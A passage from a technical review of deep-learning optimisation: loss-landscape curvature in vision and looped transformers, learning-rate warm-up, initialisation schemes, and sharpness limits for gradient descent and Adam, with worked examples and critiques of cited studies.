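Including the L2 weight penalty in the plotted loss adds a quadratic bowl to the plot. If the penalty is ½c‖θ‖² and the direction is random and filter-normalised, moving by α along it raises the penalty by about ½cα²‖θ‖². With c = 0.0005 and ‖θ‖ = 100, the increase is 2.5 at α = 1, more than half the 4.6 difference in cross-entropy between random guessing and a perfect score on 100 classes. If two networks had identical cross-entropy surfaces, the one with the smaller weight norm would therefore look flatter.

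Augmentation explains part of the disagreement. When Chen, Hsieh and Gong trained their vision transformer with strong augmentation, its training loss after random noise was added to the weights fell from 6.66 to 1.23, below the ResNet's 2.39 with basic preprocessing. Plots along random directions show average curvature, so this network would probably look flat in them, as Park and Kim found. But augmentation doesn't explain the disagreement about eigenvalues, because it raised the vision transformer's sharpness from 738.8 to 1,659.3, further from Park and Kim's result. Chen, Hsieh and Gong give no matching figure for a ResNet with augmentation, which would be needed to settle the matter. The learning rate could also contribute, because training tends to leave valleys that are too steep for its step size, which affects how sharp the final solution can be.

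The two studies mostly agree about attention. Park and Kim credit it with lowering the curvature. Chen, Hsieh and Gong found that the attention layers were flatter than the embedding and feed-forward layers, and that the network without attention was sharper than the vision transformer. Removing the softmax also raised the sharpness by two thirds. *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (2024) derives the Hessian of a single self-attention layer and shows that the softmax and the query–key product make its structure more non-linear and uneven. So attention can plausibly reduce the size of the curvature while making its pattern more complicated.

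The two studies therefore conflict only over the largest eigenvalues of whole networks, which has little bearing on which network is easier to train. In both studies, the flatter network had the higher training loss. This was the ResNet in Chen, Hsieh and Gong's study and the vision transformer in Park and Kim's. Neither study measured the networks at their random starting weights. The earliest measurement, at the end of Park and Kim's warm-up on CIFAR-100, came about 2,600 updates into training.

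### Looped transformers and the shape of the valley

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times, so it does more computation without more weights. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (Gong, Liu and Teng, 2025) attributes the advantage of looped transformers on reasoning tasks to the shape of their loss landscape.

Their main experiment uses tiny networks. Each consists of one attention layer without a softmax, which updates the vector z of the last token by

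z ← z + V E Eᵀ Kᵀ Q z

where E holds the vectors of all tokens and Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices. One network applies the layer once and the other applies it three times with the same weights, updating the vectors in E as well. The training data are 500 sequences of four symbols, such as "abbc", drawn from an alphabet of three, and the task is to predict the fourth symbol from the other three. The difficulty of a sequence is −log P, where P is its probability under the random process that generates the data, so rare sequences count as hard.

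Both networks quickly learned the easiest 40% of sequences. On the hardest 40%, the single-pass network stopped improving early, but the looped network's accuracy rose from 44.65% to 54.72% after the 150th of 600 passes over the data. Meanwhile, the single-pass network's Hessian eigenvalues hardly changed, while the looped network's collapsed towards zero, spread out again and then settled.

Gong and colleagues explain this with a landscape made of a river and a valley. The river consists of all directions with an eigenvalue below a small threshold ε, set to 0.02, along which the loss changes slowly. The valley consists of the directions with larger eigenvalues. Two numbers describe the valley's shape:

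κ = largest valley eigenvalue / smallest valley eigenvalue

𝓔 = average of 1/λ² over the valley eigenvalues λ

A valley is U-shaped if κ is close to 1 and 𝓔 is small, so that all its walls are about equally steep. It is V-shaped if both numbers are large. For example, the Hessian of 0.001x₁² + x₂² + x₃² has eigenvalues 0.002, 2 and 2. The river runs along x₁, and the valley is U-shaped, with κ = 1 and 𝓔 = 0.25. The Hessian of 0.001x₁² + 0.02x₂² + 2x₃² has eigenvalues 0.002, 0.04 and 4. This function's valley is V-shaped, with κ = 100 and 𝓔 of about 313.

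Gong and colleagues conjecture that a single-pass network has a U-shaped valley, where the optimiser gets stuck on a broad, flat floor, and that a looped network has a V-shaped valley, where hopping between the walls carries the optimiser downhill along the valley.

They support the idea with a theorem about a simplified quadratic loss in which a displacement in the valley produces a slope along the river. Under gradient descent with learning rate η, a displacement along a valley direction with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step. The total push it gives to the river is proportional to

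η [1 + (1 − ηλ) + (1 − ηλ)² + …] = 1/λ

The gentlest directions in the valley thus push hardest. In the V-shaped example, the direction with λ = 0.04 contributes 25 and the one with λ = 4 contributes 0.25. Gong and colleagues call the V-shaped valley "steep", but the advantage in the theorem comes from its least steep walls. They also give a function with valley eigenvalues of 2 and 200, and say that its steep wall would cause hopping without useful progress.

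The classification also depends on the threshold. If ε is 0.05 instead of 0.02, the direction with λ = 0.04 becomes part of the river. The valley then has only one direction, so the V-shaped example becomes U-shaped, with κ = 1 and 𝓔 = 0.06. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that too high a threshold hides the gentle directions. They recommend placing it in a gap between eigenvalues, but this only works if there is a clear gap.

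There are two further problems with using the theorem to explain the experiment. First, the starting displacement in the valley is random and symmetric around zero, so the push is as likely to point up the river as down it. The theorem bounds only the size of the push, and a large push isn't necessarily progress. Second, hopping from wall to wall requires ηλ to exceed 1. With the experiment's learning rate of 0.001 and the looped network's largest eigenvalue of about 2.84, plain gradient descent would move down the walls without crossing the floor. The experiment used Adam, which rescales the steps, so hopping remains possible, but the theorem doesn't describe Adam.

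### Does the single layer stall for lack of capacity?

A network can stop improving because it is stuck or because it has reached the best result it can represent. The data in this experiment make the second explanation plausible. Each symbol is generated from the one before it, so once the third symbol is known, the first two don't help predict the fourth. The best general rule is a table with three entries, one for each possible third symbol. No rule can always be right, because "aaaa" and "aaab" start with the same three symbols and a network gives the same answer to both.

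The single-pass network should be able to represent this table, because its residual connection carries the third symbol's vector straight to the output layer. If the output layer is trainable and the three symbols' vectors are linearly independent, the network could implement the table with its attention switched off. So it probably didn't stall for lack of capacity. It may have stalled because it had already learned the rule, in which case its static eigenvalues would indicate that training had finished.

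Higher accuracy than the table allows would have to come from accidental patterns in the 500 training sequences, such as one opening being followed by "c" more often than it should. Fitting those patterns takes a more flexible function of the first three symbols. The single-pass network's output is a polynomial of degree 3 in the token vectors, and each further pass triples the degree, so three passes give degree 27. The looped network therefore has more capacity in this sense, even though it has the same number of weights. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing the best accuracy a three-entry table can reach on these 500 sequences. On the full set, the single-pass network reached 69.25% and the looped network 72.29%.

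Gong and colleagues included a control for depth, a network with three attention layers that have separate weights. Its eigenvalues resembled those of the single-pass network. The largest was about 0.28 in its first layer, compared with 0.83 for the single-pass network and 2.84 for the looped one. They conclude that looping, not depth alone, creates the V-shaped valley. But they are comparing curvature, and testing capacity would mean measuring this network's accuracy on the hard sequences.

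Reusing weights also raises curvature through simple arithmetic. Suppose a network adds up three weights and should output 1, with the loss

½(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 1)²

If a network adds three separate weights and its loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 1)², the curvature for each weight is 1. If the three weights are a single shared weight w, the loss is ½(3w − 1)² and the curvature is 9, because the shared weight has three times the effect on the output and curvature grows with the square of that effect. The looped network's largest eigenvalue is about ten times that of the control's first layer, so much of the difference could come from sharing alone. A shared weight needs a smaller learning rate, but that doesn't make the solution any harder to find.

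The results on longer sequences are weaker evidence for the looped network than they seem. On the relatively easy sequences of 11 symbols, the looped network scored 70.28% and the single-pass network scored 55.57%. The generating process uses three transition tables in rotation. In the four-symbol training sequences, the last symbol comes from the third table, but in sequences of 8, 11, 14 or 17 symbols it comes from the first. If the task is again to predict the last symbol, the tests require a rule that neither network had to learn for its final prediction in training.

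Gong and colleagues also trained models built from GPT-2 layers on five more realistic algorithmic tasks, including addition and copying. All of the models reached nearly 100% training accuracy early on, and the looped ones did better only on sequences longer than those in training. Gong and colleagues interpret this advantage as the result of continued movement along the river after accuracy has levelled off, but they note that the Hessian is hard to analyse directly for these models.

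Their training method provides more useful evidence. It trains the single-pass network until it plateaus, then starts applying the same layer several times and continues from the same weights. On the four-symbol task, this reached the looped network's final performance about 1.26 times faster than looping from the beginning, so the point where the single-pass network stalled was a good starting point for the looped one. On the tasks with GPT-2 layers, accuracy collapsed at the switch and then recovered quickly. A plateau thus depends on what the network computes at those weights, and changing the architecture can remove it without changing the weights.

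### A funnel made from a different loss

Lam (2026), in *Energy-Entropy Regularization*, blames the landscape for a different problem, which is that very small looped transformers often fail to train. The task is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. The network has a single attention head and vectors of only 8 numbers. Lam describes its landscape as rugged, with the solution in an extremely narrow region, and reshapes it by adding three penalties to the cross-entropy:

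L_total = L_task + 0.1 L_potential + 0.001 L_kinetic + 0.02 L_entropy

L_kinetic is small when the network's internal state ends close to where it began. L_potential is the average of −ln p, where p is the largest attention weight at each position. L_entropy is the distance between the average entropy of the attention weights and a target value, which Lam set to zero.

The paper shows two surfaces side by side, a smooth funnel for L_total and a jagged one for the cross-entropy alone. These are plots of different functions, so the funnel doesn't show that the original problem has become easier. A penalty can smooth almost any function. For example, 0.1 cos(10w) has many minima, but 0.1 cos(10w) + 5w² has only one, at w = 0, where the original function is at its maximum.

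The penalties may still help because they steer the model toward the kind of attention the task requires, which has little to do with smoothness. The task requires each position to focus on a single token, and with the target set to zero, L_entropy and L_potential are both lowest when it does. When attention is spread evenly over 64 tokens, L_potential is ln 64 = 4.16 and adds 0.42 to the loss, so the optimiser can lower the loss by concentrating attention. The penalties are also in tension with Lam's own stability theorem, which favours attention that is spread out.

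Lam trained a network on sequences of 16 to 64 tokens and reports that its accuracy on sequences of 1,000 tokens jumped from 33.5% to 79.2% at around the 500th pass. That is impressive for such a small network. But the comparison is with a different looped transformer, which has four heads and vectors of 64 numbers, and was trained with a learning rate ten times lower for five times as many steps. To test the claim about the landscape, one would train the same small network with and without the penalties and plot the cross-entropy around each solution.

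### Flatter minima and click prediction

*LoopCTR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots the loss landscape of a looped transformer that predicts whether a user will click on an item. In contrast to the V-shaped valley, the plots show broader, flatter minima for models trained with more loops. The models were trained with zero to three loops, and more loops gave better predictions on all four datasets. On one dataset, built from Amazon purchases, the AUC (the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one) rose from 0.8662 to 0.8728. Tang and colleagues attribute the better generalisation to the flatter minima.

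The finding doesn't strictly contradict that of Gong and colleagues, who describe curvature during training and also expect the looped network to end in a flatter region. But Tang and colleagues' plots and scores don't measure how easily the models train, since AUC measures predictions on new data. The training loss also depends on the number of loops, because it averages the prediction errors before the first loop and after each loop. A model with three loops minimises an average of four errors and a model with one loop an average of two, so their landscapes show different loss functions.

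Tang and colleagues ran a good control that supports the architecture without relying on the loss landscape. A version with three separate layers and the same amount of computation reached an AUC of 0.8690 on the Amazon data, below the looped model's 0.8726. This suggests that sharing weights helps, perhaps because it limits overfitting.

Tang and colleagues use flat minima in the plots to explain why more loops do better, but they use sharp minima to explain a test in which fewer training loops did better. The test measured how well each model would do if someone who knew the right answer chose the best number of loops for each example. The AUC was 0.8885 for one training loop and 0.8858 for three. Tang and colleagues say that sharper minima preserve more variety between loops. A simpler explanation is that every model ran for three loops in this test, so the model trained with one loop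 was making predictions at depths where it had never been trained. Those predictions probably vary more, and the more they vary, the more someone can gain by picking the best one with hindsight. Because Tang and colleagues use flat minima to explain one result and sharp minima to explain the opposite one, either result would have fitted the plots.

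## Sharp starts: how curvature limits the learning rate

Flatness around trained weights is weak evidence of how easily a model trained. Curvature during the first steps is more closely tied to training because it sets the largest learning rate at which gradient descent is stable.

### The stability limit

Take a loss with a single weight x and its minimum at zero:

L(x) = ½λx²

The slope is λx and the second derivative is λ everywhere, so λ is the sharpness. A gradient descent step with learning rate η gives

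x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

After t steps, x is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. It shrinks towards zero only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which means η must be below 2/λ. Above that limit, each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands higher on the opposite wall.

For λ = 100, the limit is 0.02. The table shows what happens from x = 0.1, where the loss is 0.5.

| Learning rate | Each step multiplies x by | Each step multiplies the loss by | Loss after ten steps |
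|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.061 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | −2 | 4 | 524,288 |

Gradient descent can easily reach the bottom of a valley at a learning rate of 0.01 but fail in the same valley at 0.03. A sharp start therefore rules out some learning rates without showing that the model can't be trained.

Ruling out large learning rates still slows training in directions where the loss curves gently. In a landscape with many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like its own one-weight valley, and all of them share one learning rate. Suppose the sharpest direction has a curvature of 100 and a gentle one has 0.1. At η = 0.01, the gentle direction takes about 2,300 steps to cover 90% of the distance to its minimum. If the sharpest curvature were 10, η could be 0.1 and the same progress would take about 230 steps.

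Real losses are not quadratic, so the limit on the learning rate changes as the weights move. In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², the sharpness at a = 3, b = 0.4 is 18.4 and the limit is about 0.109. With η = 0.15, the loss climbs from 0.04 to 4.6 in five steps, then drops to 0.015 by the eighth. By then, overshooting has shrunk a from 3 to 1.7, where the sharpness is 6.1 and a learning rate of 0.15 is safe. With η = 0.5, the loss passes a million on the third step. A learning rate slightly above the limit can therefore push the weights into a flatter region, but one far above it makes them diverge.

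### How warm-up lowers curvature

Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, tested the limit on image classifiers and six-layer transformers. They trained most of these models using SGD with momentum, which is gradient descent that follows a running average of gradients from random batches. Training succeeded only when the weights reached a region where the sharpness was about 2/η or lower. In runs that diverged, the sharpness was above 2/η shortly beforehand.

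Small changes to a network could determine whether it trained or diverged. ResNet-50 in its usual form trained on ImageNet at learning rates as high as 10. Two versions that apply normalisation and the activation function before the weights in each block, rather than after, started with higher sharpness and diverged above 0.5 without warm-up. Transformers for English–German translation diverged without warm-up and with either 400 or 4,000 steps of it.

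During warm-up, the learning rate η rises, so the sharpness limit 2/η falls. If the rate climbs linearly to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the limit is 200 at step 100, 40 at step 500 and 20 at the end. Gilmer and colleagues found that the measured sharpness stayed close to this falling limit for much of the warm-up, even when they changed the warm-up's length. They concluded that warm-up pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Each time the limit drops below the sharpness, a mild instability moves the weights to a flatter place where training is stable again, as in the two-weight example.

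The clearest demonstration used a WideResNet, a ResNet with more filters per layer, without batch normalisation. At a learning rate of 0.1, it diverged within three steps. With 1,000 steps of warm-up to the same rate, its sharpness fell gradually and it trained normally. A version with starting weights 1.5 times as large, which had even higher sharpness, also trained successfully with warm-up.

In that enlarged version, the low limit on the learning rate also meant that larger batches hardly sped up training. Larger batches usually help because they allow larger learning rates, but the best rate for this network stayed at about 0.003 whatever the batch size. That was almost always the largest rate at which training didn't diverge. With batch normalisation, training sped up almost in proportion to the batch size.

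Some starting weights are bad enough to rule out every practical learning rate. A translation transformer without layer normalisation began with a gradient of length around 10²⁰, and Gilmer and colleagues could not get it to train with any amount of warm-up they tried. Even here, the problem was the scale of the starting weights rather than the architecture, since the model trained once they divided those weights by four, used warm-up and capped the length of the gradient. It then scored 27.10 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, against 27.01 for a published model with layer normalisation.

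### Searching for flat starting weights

An alternative to warm-up is to start training in a flat region of the loss. Dauphin and Schoenholz, in *MetaInit* (2019), proposed that good starting weights lie where the loss is close to linear locally. They rescale the random weight matrices to minimise the gradient quotient, which measures how much the gradient would change, relative to its size, after one step. For the valley ½λx², the quotient is λ. MetaInit uses random inputs, so it needs no training data, but it has to differentiate the loss three times, which takes a lot of computation.

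*GradInit* (Zhu, Kong and colleagues, 2021) targets the first step more directly. The method multiplies each block of random weights by its own scale factor, then adjusts the factors to minimise the loss after one step of the chosen optimiser at the chosen learning rate. A cap on the gradient keeps the method from doing this with one enormous step. For SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, the cap is a gradient length of 1, which by the linear approximation limits the first step's improvement to 0.1. The search takes less than 1% of the training time. With it, Zhu and colleagues trained the original transformer architecture on German–English translation without warm-up, using either Adam or SGD.

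Both methods work, but the flatness they create doesn't last. With MetaInit, the WideResNet trained at a learning rate of 0.1 without warm-up. Its sharpness started very low, then rose until it hovered around 2/η, which is 20 here. A DenseNet prepared with GradInit also started well below the limit, but within a few steps its sharpness had risen nearly to that of a network trained with warm-up and gradient clipping. GradInit optimises the loss after a single step, so it doesn't constrain where later steps take the weights. After 3,000 steps, even the gradient quotient, which MetaInit minimises directly, depended almost entirely on the learning rate.

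On ImageNet, ResNet-50 without batch normalisation reached a final accuracy of 76.2% with either GradInit or plain warm-up, and 76.0% with MetaInit. Gilmer and colleagues regard reduced sharpness as the main benefit the three methods share. Warm-up lowers sharpness gradually, while GradInit and MetaInit lower it before training starts.

They also found networks that began below the limit and diverged anyway, including transformers with layer normalisation and a WideResNet initialised with MetaInit. In each case the sharpness rose rapidly in the first steps. The WideResNet crossed the limit and diverged around step 90. A curvature measurement at the starting weights, or any plot centred there, would have wrongly indicated that these runs were stable.

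The work is several years old and mostly concerns SGD. In a short test with Adam, the optimiser used to train most transformers, the instabilities began when preconditioned sharpness crossed about 40/η, so the 2/η limit doesn't apply to Adam unchanged.

### What happens in a language model's first steps

The first section described the plateaus that Zhou and colleagues saw after a 16-step warm-up. They trained models of two sizes that follow the design of LLaMA-2, Meta's open language model from 2023, using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and batches of about 7.8 million tokens. After warm-up, they held the learning rate constant at one of five peak values, from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁻⁷ (about 0.008).

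The loss also spiked near the end of warm-up, and higher learning rates gave higher spikes. With the peak learning rate fixed at 2⁻⁷ and warm-ups ranging from 32 to 1,024 steps, shorter warm-ups produced more spikes.

To see why, Zhou and colleagues followed the run at 2⁻¹⁰ for each model size. The largest Hessian eigenvalues started high and dropped steeply. They also plotted the loss along the same random direction at successive steps, so changes in the curve come from the weights. The curves grew wider as training went on. The eigenvalues also fell in GPT-2, in models of 270 and 530 million weights, and under two other optimisers. They attribute the spikes to a short warm-up raising the learning rate while the weights are still in a sharp region, and say the spikes stop once the landscape has flattened.

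According to a footnote in the paper, sharpness is extremely low at the starting weights and jumps after the first update. The published eigenvalue curves begin after that update. Someone who measured curvature only at step zero would have concluded that a high learning rate was safe, even though the landscape one step later was sharp enough to cause spikes. Together with the transformers in Gilmer and colleagues' experiments that started below the limit and still diverged, this is strong evidence against judging a run from a plot of its starting weights alone.

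Zhou and colleagues also derived a practical rule that a larger peak learning rate needs a proportionally longer warm-up. The stability limit alone doesn't imply this, but the rule would follow if sharpness fell as k/t, where t is the step and k is a constant, because a rate η would then become safe at step t = kη/2. The warm-up that gave the best validation loss did grow in proportion for peak rates from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁻⁸, but at 2⁻⁷ it was 1,024 steps, the same as at 2⁻⁸.

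The two accounts of warm-up also differ on what causes sharpness to decay. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the learning rate small until sharpness has decayed, as though the decay doesn't depend on the rate. In Gilmer and colleagues' account, the rising rate causes the decay, so waiting at a tiny rate might achieve little. Both accounts could be partly right.

### Could growing weights widen the plots?

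Zhou and colleagues drew their direction from a standard Gaussian and don't describe rescaling it to match the size of the weights, as filter normalisation does. The curves could therefore widen simply because the weights grow, as in the unscaled VGG-9 plots.

The effect is exact for weights whose scale doesn't matter, such as those that feed straight into a normalisation layer. Multiplying such weights by c leaves the output unchanged, so the loss at a distance α from the new weights equals the loss at α/c from the old ones, and the curve becomes c times as wide. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) show in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* that the gradient shrinks by a factor of c and the curvature by c², so doubling the weights cuts the sharpness to a quarter.

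Growth of that size is plausible. At a learning rate of 2⁻¹⁰, Adam moves a weight by very roughly 0.001 per step, so a typical starting weight of 0.02 can double in 20 steps in the same direction. Transformers aren't fully invariant to the scale of their weights, but Kosson and colleagues note that many of these effects still hold approximately.

The falling eigenvalues don't settle the question, because they come from the raw Hessian, whose eigenvalues also shrink by c² when the weights grow by a factor of c. Weight growth still has a real effect on training. With plain gradient descent, doubling the weights cuts sharpness to a quarter, which raises the stable learning rate fourfold. With Adam, it only doubles the stable learning rate, because dividing by the gradient's size cancels one factor of c. The raw eigenvalues can therefore exaggerate how much safer a high learning rate has become,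 although the stability result that Zhou and colleagues prove uses the preconditioned Hessian.

### How the initialisation scheme changes early sharpness

Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, link early curvature to the height of the loss. They propose that sharpness is at most

H₀ + H₁ (L − L*)

where L* is the lowest possible loss and H₀ and H₁ are constants. As the loss falls, this ceiling comes down and a larger learning rate becomes safe.

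In the two-weight network, along the line a = b, the sharpness is 2 near the origin, where the loss is 1. It falls to 1 when ab reaches ½ and the loss is 0.25, then climbs to 4 at the solution. The ceiling describes the first stretch well but not the second, where sharpness rises while the loss keeps falling. Alimisis and colleagues saw the same pattern in a language model with 70 million weights trained by SGD. Sharpness switched from falling to rising at the same loss regardless of the learning rate, after about 20% of the total fall in loss.

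They then compared starting weights drawn with a fixed variance to the depth-scaled scheme common in GPT-style models, which gives some layers smaller weights the deeper the model is. The depth-scaled version started closer to the origin and was sharper early on. They suggest that it may need a longer warm-up, but don't report testing this.

Smaller starting weights thus made a normalised transformer sharper, whereas larger ones made Gilmer and colleagues' WideResNet sharper, so large weights do not always cause sharp starts. Normalisation probably explains the difference. Larger weights amplify the signal through successive layers when there is no normalisation. Normalisation keeps the signal the same size, so smaller weights mean only that a fixed step changes them by a larger proportion.

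These sharpness values are rough estimates. Alimisis and colleagues divide the change in the gradient between consecutive steps by the distance moved, but they compute each gradient on a different batch, so differences between batches count as curvature. In the experiments where they tested the ceiling, the learning rate was 0.0001 and they clipped gradients to length 1, so a step was at most 0.0001 long. If two batches' gradients differed by 0.1, the difference alone would add about 1,000 to the estimate. Some of the measured fall in sharpness could therefore be a fall in noise between batches.

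Their practical test doesn't depend on these estimates. They divided the peak learning rate by L/C whenever the loss L was above a threshold C of 3.5 to 4.5. With C = 4 and a starting loss of 10.8, training begins at 37% of the peak rate and reaches the full rate when the loss falls to 4. This schedule matched a tuned linear warm-up on models with 70 to 410 million weights, and both did better than no warm-up. But on the largest model, a peak rate slightly above the best one caused large spikes, and linear warm-up was less sensitive to a peak rate that was too high.

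### Explanations that start from the size of the update

Other explanations focus on how much each update changes what the network computes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, compared two places to put layer normalisation. The original transformer uses Post-LN, which normalises after adding each layer's result to its input. Pre-LN normalises the input before the layer and does not normalise the sum. In a translation model with 18 layers in each half, the Post-LN version diverged, while the Pre-LN version trained successfully.

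The usual explanation was vanishing gradients, which occur in the Post-LN decoder, the half of the model that generates the translation. Liu and colleagues replaced only the decoder with Pre-LN layers. This removed the vanishing gradients, but the model still diverged.

They blame amplification instead. A Post-LN layer's output depends heavily on what that layer has just computed, so small weight changes in every layer add up in full. Under simplifying assumptions, a random change to the weights of an N-layer network shifts its output by an amount (the variance of the shift) proportional to

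- N for Post-LN
- 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N for Pre-LN

Going from 6 to 18 layers triples the value of the Post-LN formula but raises the Pre-LN value only from 2.45 to 3.50. The shifts measured with random parameter changes fitted both formulas closely. With real Adam updates the fit was looser, but the shift was still far larger in Post-LN.

In "Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers", the result that fits the curvature explanation least well is that longer warm-up did not help. The 18-layer Post-LN model failed with 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 warm-up steps. It did train with Admin, an initialisation method that multiplies each layer's input by a factor, measured on one batch, before adding the layer's result. Admin gives Post-LN the slower, Pre-LN-like growth at the start and lets the factors change during training. The model scored 29.03 BLEU, above Pre-LN's 28.38, even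 though its gradients still vanished. On a smaller translation task, Admin also made training stable without warm-up.

*DeepNet* (2022) reports a similar sequence in Post-LN models. The first updates are far too large, and soon afterwards the model barely updates. With the same architecture but a better initialisation, the early updates stayed small and training converged.

Amplification and curvature are largely compatible explanations. If a small weight change has a large effect on the output, the loss usually curves steeply, because curvature grows with the square of that effect. Liu and colleagues expect large output shifts to make the loss surface less smooth. They explain where the sharpness comes from and show that a gentler learning rate schedule cannot always compensate for it.

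Kosson and colleagues offer a more distinct alternative. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and found that runs without warm-up made faster progress at first, then fell behind and never caught up. They trace this to three ways in which early updates are too large:

1. Adam's bias correction assumes that successive gradients agree. If they are independent noise, the correction makes the first update about 4.4 times as long as later ones, and the tenth about 1.4 times, at the usual momentum setting of 0.9.
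2. Weights start small, so an update of a given length turns a neuron's weight vector through a larger angle than it would later.
3. Early gradients from different examples point in similar directions, so their effects on the network's internal signals add up instead of cancelling.

Small changes to a neuron's weights can add up to a large change in its output if they all push the output in the same direction. Suppose a neuron has 768 inputs of size 1 and random weights of size 0.02. Its output is typically about 0.02 × √768 = 0.55. If one update changes every weight by 0.001 in this way, the output changes by 768 × 0.001 = 0.77, which is more than its original size, although each weight has changed by only 5%.

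Kosson and colleagues then changed the optimiser to remove these causes one at a time. Warm-up still had a clear advantage when every update had a fixed length, and a smaller one when the angle was fixed as well. The run without warm-up did best only when they also raised momentum to 0.98, which spreads each gradient over more steps. They still recommend a short warm-up, because removing it takes large changes to the optimiser that they tested on few models.

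Oversized updates can permanently damage a network even if training never diverges. In a small image classifier, Kosson and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 128 for the first 5 of 205 passes over the data. This lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 88.2% and left many neurons stuck at zero. With the biases frozen during those passes, accuracy was 92.3%. The stability limit predicts when steps grow, but not whether a run that looks stable will end up worse.

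Zhou and colleagues tried to rule out optimiser-based explanations. They saw the same spikes with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of each matrix update across directions. This is fair evidence that Adam's bias correction is not the only cause, but correlated gradients would affect Muon too. They also saw larger spikes with a small batch and no warm-up. But that batch had about 0.49 million tokens, a size at which Kosson and colleagues found that correlated gradients matter. The experiment also removed warm-up, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

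A better test would use Kosson and colleagues' fixed-angle optimiser, because it also holds the length of each neuron's weights constant. If the eigenvalues still dropped sharply after the first few steps, growing weights could not be the reason. If they stayed level and the spikes disappeared anyway, the size of the updates would be the better explanation for warm-up.

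## Measuring curvature along the optimiser's path

Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, sets the stability limit, but the Hessian of a large transformer is too big to store. Researchers instead estimate sharpness from Hessian-vector products, or test how far the weights can move along a real update before the loss rises. Both methods can track curvature during training. For Adam, the curvature that matters differs from the curvature a loss landscape plot shows.

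### Sharpness without the full Hessian

The Hessian-vector product Hv, which backpropagation can compute as described earlier, costs roughly two backward passes, however many entries the Hessian has.

Power iteration turns these products into an estimate of the sharpness:

1. Start with a random vector y of length 1.
2. Compute Hy.
3. Divide the result by its length to get a new y.
4. Repeat until the curvature along y, which is y·Hy, stops changing.

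Each round multiplies the part of y along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so y gradually turns toward the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This is slow when the second-largest eigenvalue is close to the largest, and a random y starts out almost perpendicular to the top eigenvector. In a network with a billion weights, if the second-largest eigenvalue is 90% of the largest, y can need about 120 rounds to come within 0.1 radians of the top eigenvector, or about 240 backward passes for one measurement.

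Kalra and colleagues also point out that the fast attention code used in training typically doesn't support second derivatives, and that the iterations used to estimate curvature sometimes fail to converge. Most studies have therefore measured networks of about 10 million weights.

Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, reduced the computation by starting each measurement from the eigenvector found at the previous training step. They computed the exact Hessian of a four-layer transformer and found that its top eigenvector usually turned by less than 0.1 radians per step. Five Hessian-vector products from this warm start gave a smaller error than 20 from a random one. The method's weakness is that power iteration finds the eigenvalue furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. Meterez and colleagues found large negative eigenvalues in a transformer's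 preconditioned Hessian, and an estimate that settled on one of those would not show how close training was to the stability limit.

### Why Adam needs a different sharpness

Adam divides each weight's step by the root of a running average of its squared gradient, so a weight with small gradients gets a larger effective learning rate. To account for this, researchers put the divisors on the diagonal of a matrix P and compute the largest eigenvalue of

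P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

This is the preconditioned sharpness. If the Hessian has no interactions between weights, the formula divides each weight's curvature by its typical gradient size. The table applies it to two weights, using the Adam limit derived below.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 0.01 | 100 |
| Typical gradient | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Preconditioned curvature | 1,000 | 100 |
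| Largest stable learning rate, gradient descent | 200 | 0.02 |
| Largest stable learning rate, Adam | 0.038 | 0.38 |

On a plot, the first weight's direction would look flat and the second's would look like a canyon. The canyon limits the step size for gradient descent, but the flat direction limits it for Adam. The distance to the minimum along each direction is the slope divided by the curvature, which is 0.001 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. Adam moves both weights by roughly the same amount per step, so as the step size grows, it overshoots the nearer minimum first.

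### Where the threshold of 38/η comes from

Adam's other running average, of the gradient itself, raises the limit. Suppose the divisors are constant, and let λ be the preconditioned curvature in one direction and x the distance from the valley floor. With momentum β, the updates are

m ← βm + (1 − β)λx

x ← x − ηm

The second rule means that ηm always equals the last change in x. Substituting this into the first rule removes m:

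x(next) = [1 + β − η(1 − β)λ] · x(now) − β · x(previous)

At the edge between shrinking and growing, x jumps from one wall of the valley to the other and keeps its size, so x(next) = −x(now) and x(previous) = −x(now). This gives

η(1 − β)λ = 2 + 2β, or λ = (2 + 2β) / (η(1 − β))

With the usual β = 0.9, the limit is (3.8/0.1)/η = 38/η, compared with 2/η without momentum. Momentum raises the limit because gradients on opposite walls of a valley have opposite signs and largely cancel in the running average.

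The figure of 38 applies only when β = 0.9. Zhou and colleagues trained with β = 0.95, for which the limit is 78/η. Weight decay hardly changes the limit. Kalra and colleagues show that a decay strength γ replaces 2/η with 2/η − γ, which lowers 2,000 to 1,999.9 when η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1.

The derivation holds the divisors fixed, but in training they change at every step, which can create instability even when the landscape stays the same. If the first weight's typical gradient in the example above had started at 0.001, its preconditioned curvature would have been 10. As the gradient shrank to 0.00001, the preconditioned curvature would have risen to 1,000, although the curvature itself stayed at 0.01. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) derives the same momentum condition and reports that crossing the limit accurately predicted loss spikes in a one-dimensional test.

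### Two optimisers on one landscape

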